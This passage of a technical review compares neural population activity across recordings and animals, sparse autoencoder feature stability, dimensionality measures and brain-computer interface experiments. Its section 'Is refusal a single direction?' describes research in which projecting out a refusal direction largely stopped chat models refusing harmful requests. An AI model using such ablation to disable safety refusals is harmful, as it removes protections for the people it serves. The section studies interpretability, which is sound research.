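Searching for independent components recovers the sources if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Two independent sources that are equally likely to take any value in the same range fill a square, and only axes parallel to its sides give independent values. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same along any pair of perpendicular axes.

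### Comparing recordings of different neurons

A second animal has different neurons, so its activity space has different axes and there are no common directions to compare. Even in one animal, an implanted electrode picks up different cells as the weeks pass. Neuroscientists therefore compare time courses, usually with canonical correlation analysis (CCA):

1. Take the same number of trials of each movement from both recordings and put them in matching order. Apply PCA to each recording and keep, say, ten components. The results are two tables, **L**_A and **L**_B, with a row for each time bin.
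2. Replace the columns of each table with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space. Call the new tables **Q**_A and **Q**_B.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition **Q**_Aᵀ**Q**_B = **USV**ᵀ. The numbers on the diagonal of **S** are the canonical correlations.

The largest canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one recording's components and any weighted sum of the other's. Each later one is the highest for sums uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs. If **L**_B equals **L**_A multiplied by any invertible matrix, all the correlations are 1. CCA therefore tests whether the space of time courses recurs, but not whether the individual axes within it do.

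In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) applied CCA to recordings made over periods of three weeks to two years as six monkeys reached for targets. They divided the correlations between days by those between two blocks of trials on the same day. In the motor cortex of one monkey, this ratio averaged 0.93 after alignment and 0.38 without it, and other implants gave similar results.

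Alignment also made it possible to reuse a classifier that predicted the intended target from activity during planning. In one example with eight targets, a classifier was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained and 54% of the time on another day after alignment. Without alignment, a classifier based directly on the recorded neurons was right 23% of the time.

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, used 21 sessions from three monkeys to compare 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys. After alignment, the correlations between monkeys' activity were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from one session. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity could predict another monkey's hand movements, although somewhat less accurately than one trained on the same monkey. The ten components used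 for the alignment captured about 60% of the variance, so these results don't show how much of the rest is shared.

### What alignment finds in unrelated data

CCA looks for the best possible agreement, so it finds some in any data. For two unrelated sets of m white-noise signals recorded at T time points, the largest canonical correlation is about

2√(a(1 − a)), with a = m/T

Safaie and colleagues used 15 reaches to each of eight targets and 15 time bins per reach, or 1,800 time points. With ten components, the formula gives 0.15, but it would give 1 with only 20 time points. Smooth signals have fewer independent time points than white noise, so they agree more by chance.

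Safaie and colleagues measured this chance agreement by shuffling the targets and aligning windows of activity taken from random moments in the sessions. These windows contained real neural activity but no shared movement, and their correlations were far lower. Correlations were also far lower for maximum entropy surrogates.

Gallego and colleagues also multiplied each trial's time courses by one cycle of a cosine. This kept the activity for different targets in separate clusters but made the time courses harder to align. CCA therefore doesn't make every pair of recordings look alike.

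### Could the shared task explain the match?

A more serious objection, which these controls don't answer, is that animals that make the same movements may have similar time courses in motor cortex merely because the activity follows the movement. In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, the match between two monkeys means that in both brains, the path for a reach at 0 degrees is closer to the path for 45 degrees than to the path for 180 degrees. Almost any system that controls or senses the arm could have that arrangement.

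Some of the evidence supports the objection. Activity differed more when one monkey did two related tasks than when two monkeys did the same task. The mice's movements varied more than the monkeys' did, and activity was less correlated between mice than between monkeys.

Gallego and colleagues tested a simple version of the objection by simulating neurons tuned to the direction and speed of the hand. They fitted the tuning to each day's recordings and fed in that day's actual movements. The simulated populations aligned to some degree, but significantly less well than the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that richer tuning might narrow the gap.

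Safaie and colleagues checked whether the arrangement of the targets was enough to explain the match. They averaged activity over each reach, aligned the averages, and applied the resulting axes to the full time courses. The correlations were much lower than with the earlier axes, though some drop was inevitable because CCA had fitted those axes to maximise these correlations. They also found a match while monkeys were planning a reach but not yet moving. Feedback from the moving arm can't explain that match, but seeing the same target still could.

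Their most direct reply was to train artificial networks to make the same reaches with different internal activity. Besides penalising errors in the movement, they penalised similarity to a network that they had trained earlier:

loss = movement error + α(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²)

where c₁ to c₄ are the leading canonical correlations between the two networks. Raising α made the networks' activity less alike, while their movements stayed similar. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee similar dynamics.

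Safaie and colleagues suggest that the match between animals comes from constraints that evolution places on brain development. Their simulation gives this idea little support. Networks trained without the penalty aligned better than those trained with it, even though they started from different random weights and had no evolutionary history. They did share a task, an architecture and a training method, so the same dynamics may be the easiest solution for any learner of a given kind.

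Behaviour can also stay stable while activity changes in a real brain. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed long-term recordings from the parietal cortex of mice. Activity representing the animal's position and movement drifted over days and weeks with no obvious change in behaviour. The drift was much more constrained than expected by chance, but it continually made any fixed readout less accurate.

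CCA could hide such a drift because it compensates for any linear change, whether in the sample of neurons or in the brain itself. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a change in the brain. An experimenter can refit the alignment every day, but the neurons downstream would need their own way to compensate.

### Two autoencoders, one set of activations

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of a model share its activation space, so researchers can compare their directions without first aligning the spaces. Only the order of the dictionary entries is arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize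 total cosine similarity.

A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in 768 dimensions almost never come that close. In an autoencoder with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in one with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight.

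Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature's average chance of reappearing in another run was about 75%. They used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions, which may explain part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The type of autoencoder matters too:

| Type, with active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
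|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty, 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK, 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

PCA has no random starting point, so it would score 100% on this test, apart from arbitrary signs, even when its components are phantom oscillations. The ReLU features' score therefore doesn't show that they are the most real.

Features from two training runs can also match because the runs started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to an earlier finding that features match between neighbouring layers. If two autoencoders start from the same random directions and each direction keeps a similarity of 0.9 to its start, the two trained versions of a direction will have a similarity of about 0.9²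 = 0.81, enough to pass the 0.7 test, even if training changed them in unrelated ways.

### Why features fail to reappear

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an autoencoder trained on part of the data must learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Both must have the same training objective, sampling error must vanish as the amount of data grows, training must come close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. More data cannot make this last condition, called identifiability, hold.

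More training data makes autoencoder features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality after 5 million. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

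Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima in which training can get stuck. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute them to ambiguous axes, and used artificial data to show that this ambiguity could be enough to cause them. They generated the data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because each run divided the same plane differently.

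The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable features there spread over an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one autoencoder, which worked almost as well on another. So the unstable features occupy similar regions in different runs, but this doesn't prove that they all come from ambiguous axes.

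Several groups have tried to make features more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the fact that the encoder and decoder can turn independently, and reports that aligning them makes dictionaries more similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

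Such pooling may discard real features. Paulo and Belrose found one feature, with only one of two seeds, that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automated description scored 0.87, but the most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. If a feature fails to reappear in a second run, that is only weak evidence against it. When each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a real feature, two given runs will both find it only 11% of the time, but at least one of nine runs will find it 97% of the time.

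Unstable features seem to matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, then removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower frequency. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

### Larger dictionaries

Changing the dictionary's size changes the features even more systematically. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2. They then added features one at a time from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there.

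Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the autoencoder half its size, and these tended to improve the reconstruction. One responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller autoencoder had no feature for. When this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

Other features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six directions and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger dictionary can have a direction for each of the nine combinations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each with a coefficient of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2. A single "blue square" direction of length one needs a coefficient of only √2, or about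 1.41. Training therefore pushes the dictionary towards the combination, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Many features in a large dictionary are therefore not elementary, although nearly half of the variance remained unexplained.

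### One dictionary for several models

Researchers have also begun to train one dictionary for several language models. *SharedSAE* (2026), by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, used four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of features. The training objective included reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' coefficients. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did. A feature's values in different models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as the values of features that the researchers paired after training separate autoencoders.

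Some of this agreement is built in, because features that the models jointly select as active will be active together. Ognev and colleagues therefore also let each model select features alone. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations under joint selection but fell behind when the models selected separately, and the variance it explained in Gemma-3 dropped from 63% to 25%. Their own method still performed well, partly because they had trained it half the time with a single model selecting the features.

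A harder test is to add a model that had no part in building the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary, trained only a new encoder and decoder, and got reconstructions nearly as good as a separate autoencoder's. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates activations from different models into a common space. An autoencoder trained in that space on four models left 13 to 15% of their variance unexplained, and only 11% for OLMo, which wasn't one of the four. But these figures measure error within the common space, so they don't count anything lost in translating the activations.

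All these models also processed the same text, so a feature that detects a single word could match across models that have little else in common. Attaching a randomised model to the frozen dictionary would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

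## Does a small number of dimensions say anything about the system?

Neuroscientists often report that a few components account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. This alone doesn't show that the circuit works with only a few variables, because the count depends on the definition of dimension, the task, and the number of neurons recorded. Each of these can change the count by a factor of ten or more.

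### Two coordinates in six dimensions

Grid cells, found in a part of the rat brain involved in navigation, show why the definition matters. Each grid cell fires at many places in an enclosure, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted by different amounts.

An idealised hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If **x** is the rat's position and **x**_i is the shift of cell i, the cell's activity is

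r_i(**x**) = cos(**k**₁·(**x** − **x**_i)) + cos(**k**₂·(**x** − **x**_i)) + cos(**k**₃·(**x** − **x**_i)), up to a constant

Each term splits into cos(**k**·**x**) cos(**k**·**x**_i) + sin(**k**·**x**) sin(**k**·**x**_i). Every cell's activity is therefore a weighted sum of the same six functions of position, a sine and a cosine for each wave. The joint activity spans six linear dimensions, no matter how many cells we record.

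Yet the two coordinates of **x** determine all of it. Because the three wave vectors add up to zero, the phases of two waves fix the phase of the third. Each of the two free phases returns to its starting value after a full turn, so together they describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The embedding dimension is six and the intrinsic dimension is two, in terms that The Transmitter credits to Mehrdad Jazayeri and Srdjan Ostojic.

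In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for the torus in six modules from three rats. They kept six principal components, which explained an especially large share of the variance. They then plotted the activity in three dimensions using UMAP, a nonlinear mapping method, and the plot looked like a torus.

To test the shape without relying on a drawing, they placed a ball around each data point and let the balls grow until they merged, recording which holes appeared and how long each lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features, which lasted longer than any hole in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

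The shuffles shifted the spikes in time, which breaks the coordination between cells, so it is fairly easy for real data to beat them. The recordings from sleeping rats are better evidence. The rats had no enclosure to explore, yet the torus still appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and the cells kept their relative places on it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a two-dimensional torus in mice running on a wheel, which is one-dimensional movement. The number of coordinates therefore doesn't simply follow the animal's current behaviour.

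Gardner and colleagues see this as support for models in which connections among grid cells confine their activity to a torus. Other influences may also contribute to the shape. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reports evidence from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in the emergence of the torus.

### Counting with the participation ratio

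Real data rarely stop at exactly six dimensions, because noise spreads a little variance over all of them. One common solution is to count the components needed to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio, which requires no cut-off:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are the eigenvalues, or variances along the components. For the toy recording of two neurons, whose eigenvalues were 8 and 2, the ratio is 10²/(64 + 4) = 1.47. If the two eigenvalues were equal, the ratio would be 2, and n equal eigenvalues would give n. A small component therefore counts as a fraction of a dimension.

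| Data | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Toy recording of two neurons | 1.5 | 2 |
| Idealised grid cells | 6 | 6 |
| One component with 50% of the variance, 100 with 0.5% each | 4.0 | 81 |
| Twelve months whose similarity is 0.6^d | 6.1 | 8 |
| Long random walk in many dimensions | 2.5 | 6 |

The third row shows how much the two measures can differ. The participation ratio squares each variance, so a hundred small components barely affect it. The last two rows show that neither measure captures the intrinsic dimension. The months lie on a loop, so one coordinate is enough to locate each of them, yet they score much higher than a random walk that takes every step in a new dimension.

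### What the task allows

The design of an experiment can limit how many dimensions an analysis can find. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, give the simple example of three centred points, which always fit in a plane. In general, the averages for k conditions span at most k − 1 dimensions after centring, because the deviations from the overall mean add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others. If a researcher averages activity over time for each of eight reach directions, PCA can find at most seven components, even with a million neurons.

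Keeping the time course raises this cap, but smoothness then imposes another. Suppose the similarity of population activity at two moments falls off with the time d between them as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly activity changes. The participation ratio is one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs of moments. For a task of length L much longer than ℓ, and ignoring centring and the ends of the task, this gives

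PR ≈ L/(√π ℓ)

A 600-millisecond movement with an ℓ of 100 milliseconds has a ratio of about 3.4. If the movement can also go in any direction around a circle, and similarity falls off over 60 degrees in the same way, direction contributes another factor of 360/(√π × 60) ≈ 3.4. When the two effects on similarity multiply, so do the factors, giving a total of about 11.

Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli generalised this reasoning into an upper bound on the number of dimensions, called neuronal task complexity. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* notes that the bound is low for common neuroscience tasks and often grows exponentially with the number of task parameters. A participation ratio of ten in a reaching experiment may therefore reveal more about reaching in a laboratory than about motor cortex. If the number of dimensions is well below the bound, the task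 doesn't explain the gap, and the circuit becomes a more plausible explanation.

More varied experiments can show whether a low number of dimensions came from the task. Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, showed monkeys stimuli that varied in complexity and found that the dimensionality of the responses changed systematically with the stimuli. To learn whether a circuit can produce activity outside its usual dimensions, an experimenter has to give the animal a reason to try, as some learning experiments with monkeys do.

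Researchers can see the effect of the task in artificial networks by keeping the number of units fixed. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks with 256 units on twenty simple tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its activity spread out from a point towards a ring, forming a cone with two coordinates: time since the start of the trial and the angle of the response.

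The cone was bent, so a PCA-based count that compared the data with shuffled versions gave seven dimensions. A local estimate of the intrinsic dimension gave 2.35. Across the twenty tasks, the local estimates were usually between two and four. They also varied less between networks trained on the same task than the participation ratio did, so the intrinsic dimension better reflected what the networks had in common.

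### High counts from visual cortex

The best-known evidence for high-dimensional activity comes from Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images, each of them twice. Neurons respond differently to the same image on different occasions, and ordinary PCA would count this variation as extra dimensions. The team therefore devised cross-validated PCA, which keeps only what repeats:

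1. Apply PCA to the responses from the first showing, which gives directions **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on.
2. For each image s, project both responses onto direction **u**_n. Call the centred response to the first showing **x**_s and the response to the second **y**_s.
3. Multiply the two projections and average over all S images: (1/S) Σ (**u**_n·**x**_s)(**u**_n·**y**_s).

If the noise is independent between showings, it averages out of the product, leaving the variance that the images produce. Suppose that along some direction the images contribute a variance of 1 and the noise contributes 4. PCA on one showing would give a variance of 5, PCA on the average of the two showings would give 3, and the cross-validated estimate would be about 1.

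The variances fell slowly, with the n-th component having about 1/n of the variance of the first. The pattern remained even after the researchers altered the images to remove a similar pattern of their own. Stringer and colleagues interpreted it as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. A code with equal variance in every dimension would use its neurons most efficiently, but two nearly identical images could then produce very different activity. They argued mathematically that a code would have this problem if its variances fell any more slowly than 1/n.

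Pospisil and Pillow found that cross-validated PCA is biased because noise affects which directions PCA chooses in the first step, even though the later steps remove it from the variance. Suppose the images produce variances of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular directions, and noise turns the PCA axes by 45 degrees. The image-related variance along each axis is then (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so an uneven spectrum looks flat. In simulations matched to the mouse recordings, the method consistently made the variances appear to fall more slowly than they did.

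Their alternative estimates the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on, without choosing directions, and then finds a spectrum that fits these averages. For the same recordings, the estimated eigenvalues declined slowly at first, then about 20% more steeply than the 1/n law. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation has substantially fewer dimensions than earlier work suggested. The representation is still far from simple, since its ten largest components held only about 30% of the variation.

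The number of recorded neurons matters too. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, explain why the growth should eventually slow. They write the participation ratio for N neurons as

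PR = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

where v is the spread of the neurons' variances, m is the average covariance between neurons and s is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. If v and m are zero and s is 0.1, the ratio is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. Correlations too weak to notice in any single pair thus limit the whole population to about 100 dimensions.

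Dahmen and colleagues applied the formula to recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in mouse visual cortex while the screen stayed grey. They estimated that the ratio would level off by the time recordings reached a few thousand neurons. To check such extrapolations, they used samples of 275 neurons in frontal cortex to predict the ratio for 10,000, and the prediction agreed well with the measured value.

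Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex at once and reported that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons, without an upper limit. This may not conflict with the result from Dahmen and colleagues, who sampled local circuits, where new neurons resemble those already recorded, and used the participation ratio, which gives little weight to small components. If variances follow the 1/n law, increasing the number of components from 100 to 10,000 raises the participation ratio only from 16 to 58. A count of every component that rises reliably above the noise could keep growing long after the ratio has almost stopped.

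### Are the high counts due to curvature?

A population that represents very few variables can still fill a great many linear dimensions. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* works this out for neurons with bell-shaped tuning to an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing. If the width of the tuning curve is a fraction σ of the full circle, the wave that goes round p times has a variance proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²). Narrow tuning gives the faster waves more variance, and the number of components needed for 95% of the total is about

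1.96/(√2 πσ) = 0.44/σ

For a single angle, that makes about four components when σ is 0.1 and 44 when it is 0.01. With several variables, the waves for each variable combine with the waves for the others, so the counts multiply. For eight variables, even broadly tuned neurons need more than 600,000 components. Recording more neurons or removing noise doesn't reduce the number, because the extra dimensions come from the curvature of the manifold.

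Perich (2026) uses this distinction in *Dimensionality* to argue that researchers who report high counts may not disagree with those who report low ones. A sheet of paper has two dimensions, and an origami crane folded from it takes up three. Locating the crane's wings requires the three-dimensional shape, but reading text printed on the sheet requires unfolding it. Similarly, a recording of 1,000 neurons might need 900 principal components and still have a much simpler description.

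Perich takes no position on whether any particular brain region works this way, but Fadanni and colleagues ran a relevant test for mouse visual cortex. They reanalysed recordings from one of the mice in the 2019 study, using a method that estimates intrinsic dimension within small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. They centre the points in a neighbourhood, scale the vector from the centre to each point to length one, and measure the distances between the scaled points. In D dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√D in size, so the distances cluster more tightly as D grows. On a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, the method estimated 2.73 dimensions from all the points together and 2.04 when applied locally.

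| Measure, for 2,800 images shown to one mouse | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Principal components for 95% of variance | about 1,200 |
| Participation ratio | about 140 |
| Local intrinsic dimension, two recordings | 215 and 189 |
| Nearest-neighbour method, two recordings | about 55 and 30 |

The nearest-neighbour method gives values that are far too low when the true dimension is high. Fadanni and colleagues report roughly 150 dimensions and no sign of significant curvature. The gap between 1,200 and 150 comes mostly from components with very little variance.

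Folding can reconcile high and low counts, as it does for the grid cells, but it doesn't seem to explain the high counts in visual cortex. The variety of the images probably matters more. When the same mouse saw only 32 images, the estimate of intrinsic dimension fell to about 20, and with 32 moving stripe patterns it was about 12. The estimate of 150 comes from a single mouse and may also partly reflect the choice of images.

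### Is refusal a single direction?

Language models have an embedding dimension and an intrinsic dimension as well, and the limit of k − 1 applies to them with particular force. A common way to find a feature is to average a model's activations over two sets of prompts and subtract:

**r** = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one vector, so the method would return a single direction whether the model had one representation of harmful requests or twenty.

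Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models, they chose the best of the directions obtained at different layers and token positions. They then scaled **r** to length one and replaced each activation **h** with **h** − (**r**·**h**)**r**, which largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones. Unlike the subtraction, these interventions provide evidence that the direction affects refusal, though other directions might affect it too.

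Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions that suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They found several, including whole cones of directions that each control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative weights.

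A cone is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it may seem. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two activation values exceeds 4, and harmful requests produce the values (3, 3). Removing the direction at angle θ to the horizontal axis leaves a sum of 3(1 − sin 2θ). That sum is at most 3 for every θ from 0 to 90 degrees, so the model complies. A two-dimensional cone of directions therefore controls refusal, although the decision depends only on the sum.

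Wollschläger and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, under which two directions count as independent only if intervening on one leaves the model's values along the other unchanged in later layers. Directions at right angles can fail this test, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. They found directions that pass. In the toy example, the two values could be independent signals that are combined only at the final decision, so the number of dimensions would depend on whether we count before or after the signals are added.

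Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such a distinction between stages in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A direction at the end of the user's instruction reflected whether the model judged the request to be harmful, while a direction at the end of the full prompt was more closely tied to whether it would refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction could make them refuse without changing that judgement. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal.

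Using more sets of prompts raises the maximum number of dimensions a researcher can find, but doesn't establish the true number. Comparing each of ten kinds of harmful request with harmless ones can give up to ten distinct directions, and with finite samples it almost certainly will, because chance differences between prompts keep the directions from being exactly parallel. To correct for this, a researcher could adapt cross-validated PCA by collecting two separate sets of prompts for each kind of request, treating them as the two showings of an image, and counting only the dimensions that appear in both.

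### One curve, many dictionary entries

Sparse autoencoders are prone to the opposite error, because they can turn one variable into many features. Suppose that a model represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius one, and that an autoencoder has K evenly spaced directions for it, of which only one may be active at a time. If the point lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the squared error is sin²φ. Averaged over the circle, this comes to

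½[1 − sin(2π/K)/(2π/K)] ≈ π²/(3K²)

| Dictionary entries for the circle | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 82% |
| 8 | 95% |
| 16 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 99.7% |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter, so training favors dividing the circle further. The result is 16 or 32 features that each respond to a narrow range of angles, and none of them shows that the angles form a circle. A sparsity penalty also favors more features, because an exact reconstruction needs coefficients that sum to 1.27 on average with four directions but only 1.01 with 16.

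Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. They found dictionary features that each responded to a range of character counts in a line. The ranges overlapped and were wider for longer lines. Individually, these features look like separate detectors for short, medium and long lines. The researchers could see the twisting curve only when they examined the features together. Engels and colleagues likewise had to group dictionary entries before they could see the circles formed by weekdays and by months.

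This splitting can also use up entries that could have represented rarer features. Suppose the circle is in use for 1% of tokens. Going from 16 to 32 entries lowers the average error by about 0.0001, or 6 millionths per added entry. An entry for a separate feature of the same strength that occurs in 3 tokens per million would lower it by only 3 millionths, so the autoencoder reaches a lower error by dividing the circle further and ignoring the rare feature. Once the circle has 32 entries, the rare feature becomes the better use of a new entry, because another doubling would lower the error by less than 1 millionth per added entry.

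For a surface with two coordinates, the error falls only in proportion to 1/K, and splitting remains worthwhile for much longer. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analysed this competition in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*. Their model predicts that, under some conditions, autoencoders will use so many entries for curved variables that they find far fewer features than they have entries. Whether autoencoders trained on real language models meet those conditions is still unclear.

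## Is the brain bound by the components found in it?

If the components in a recording reflect limits of the circuit, an animal should find it hard to produce activity outside them, even for a reward. Ordinary recordings can't test this, because the animal has no reason to try to produce such activity. It is also unclear which patterns would count as success, because nobody knows exactly how muscles and other brain areas respond to a population's activity.

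A brain-computer interface solves both problems. It records neurons and converts their activity into cursor movements using a rule the experimenter wrote. As *Constraints on neural redundancy* points out, the experimenter therefore knows exactly which activity patterns produce the same movement.

Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two neurons that always fire at the same rate, and the cursor moves right when the sum of their rates is high. If the experimenter reverses the rule, the monkey can still move the cursor right by firing both neurons less. If the cursor instead follows the difference between the two rates, nothing the monkey normally does will move it, and the monkey would have to learn to fire the neurons at different rates. A component therefore leads to a testable prediction about what an animal can learn.

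### Changing the rule inside and outside the manifold

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran this test with two monkeys. Electrodes in the arm region of motor cortex provided 85 to 91 units a day, each unit being all the spikes that one electrode picked up. The monkeys moved the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets. The rule had two stages:

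1. Every 45 milliseconds, factor analysis reduced the spike counts to ten numbers, called factors. Unlike PCA, this method separates the variation that units share from the variation private to each unit. Sadtler and colleagues called the ten-dimensional space of shared variation the intrinsic manifold.
2. A Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new measurement, converted the ten factors into horizontal and vertical velocity.

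This manifold is flat. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, would call it a subspace and reserve "manifold" for a reproducible shape that may be curved.

If **u** is the list of spike counts, **B** the matrix that extracts and scales the factors, and **K** the matrix that turns factors into velocity, new activity contributes **KBu** to the cursor's velocity. Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers changed the rule in one of two ways:

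inside the manifold: **KPBu**

outside the manifold: **KBQu**

**P** shuffles the ten factors and **Q** shuffles the units. After an inside change, the cursor still depends on the same ten factors, so the monkey can succeed by reusing familiar patterns for different movements. After an outside change, the rule combines units that don't normally vary together in that way, so the monkey has to produce new combinations.

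The monkey's existing activity could still move the cursor under both kinds of rule. Sadtler and colleagues predicted how that activity would move the cursor under millions of possible shuffles, then picked ones that would turn the movement, typically by 20 to 44 degrees, and still leave the cursor with some speed. The experiment measured whether the monkey could improve its control from there.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to learn the new rule. Sadtler and colleagues combined the success rate and the time to reach the target into a single score, where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant a full return to the earlier level. They scored each session by its best block of 50 trials, so chance variation alone would push the score above 0, but it would do so for both kinds of change.

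The monkeys regained good control after changes inside the manifold but remained impaired after changes outside it. Sadtler and colleagues compared 42 inside sessions with 54 outside sessions, and the difference was significant in each monkey (P < 10⁻⁶ and P < 10⁻³). When the original rule returned after an inside change, the monkeys briefly did worse, as people do when they take off distorting glasses they have got used to. They showed no such impairment after outside changes, which suggests that they had learned little. This second difference was significant in only one monkey.

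### Other reasons the outside changes might be harder

The researchers considered five other explanations for the difference:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Outside changes did more damage at the start | The initial drop in performance was about the same |
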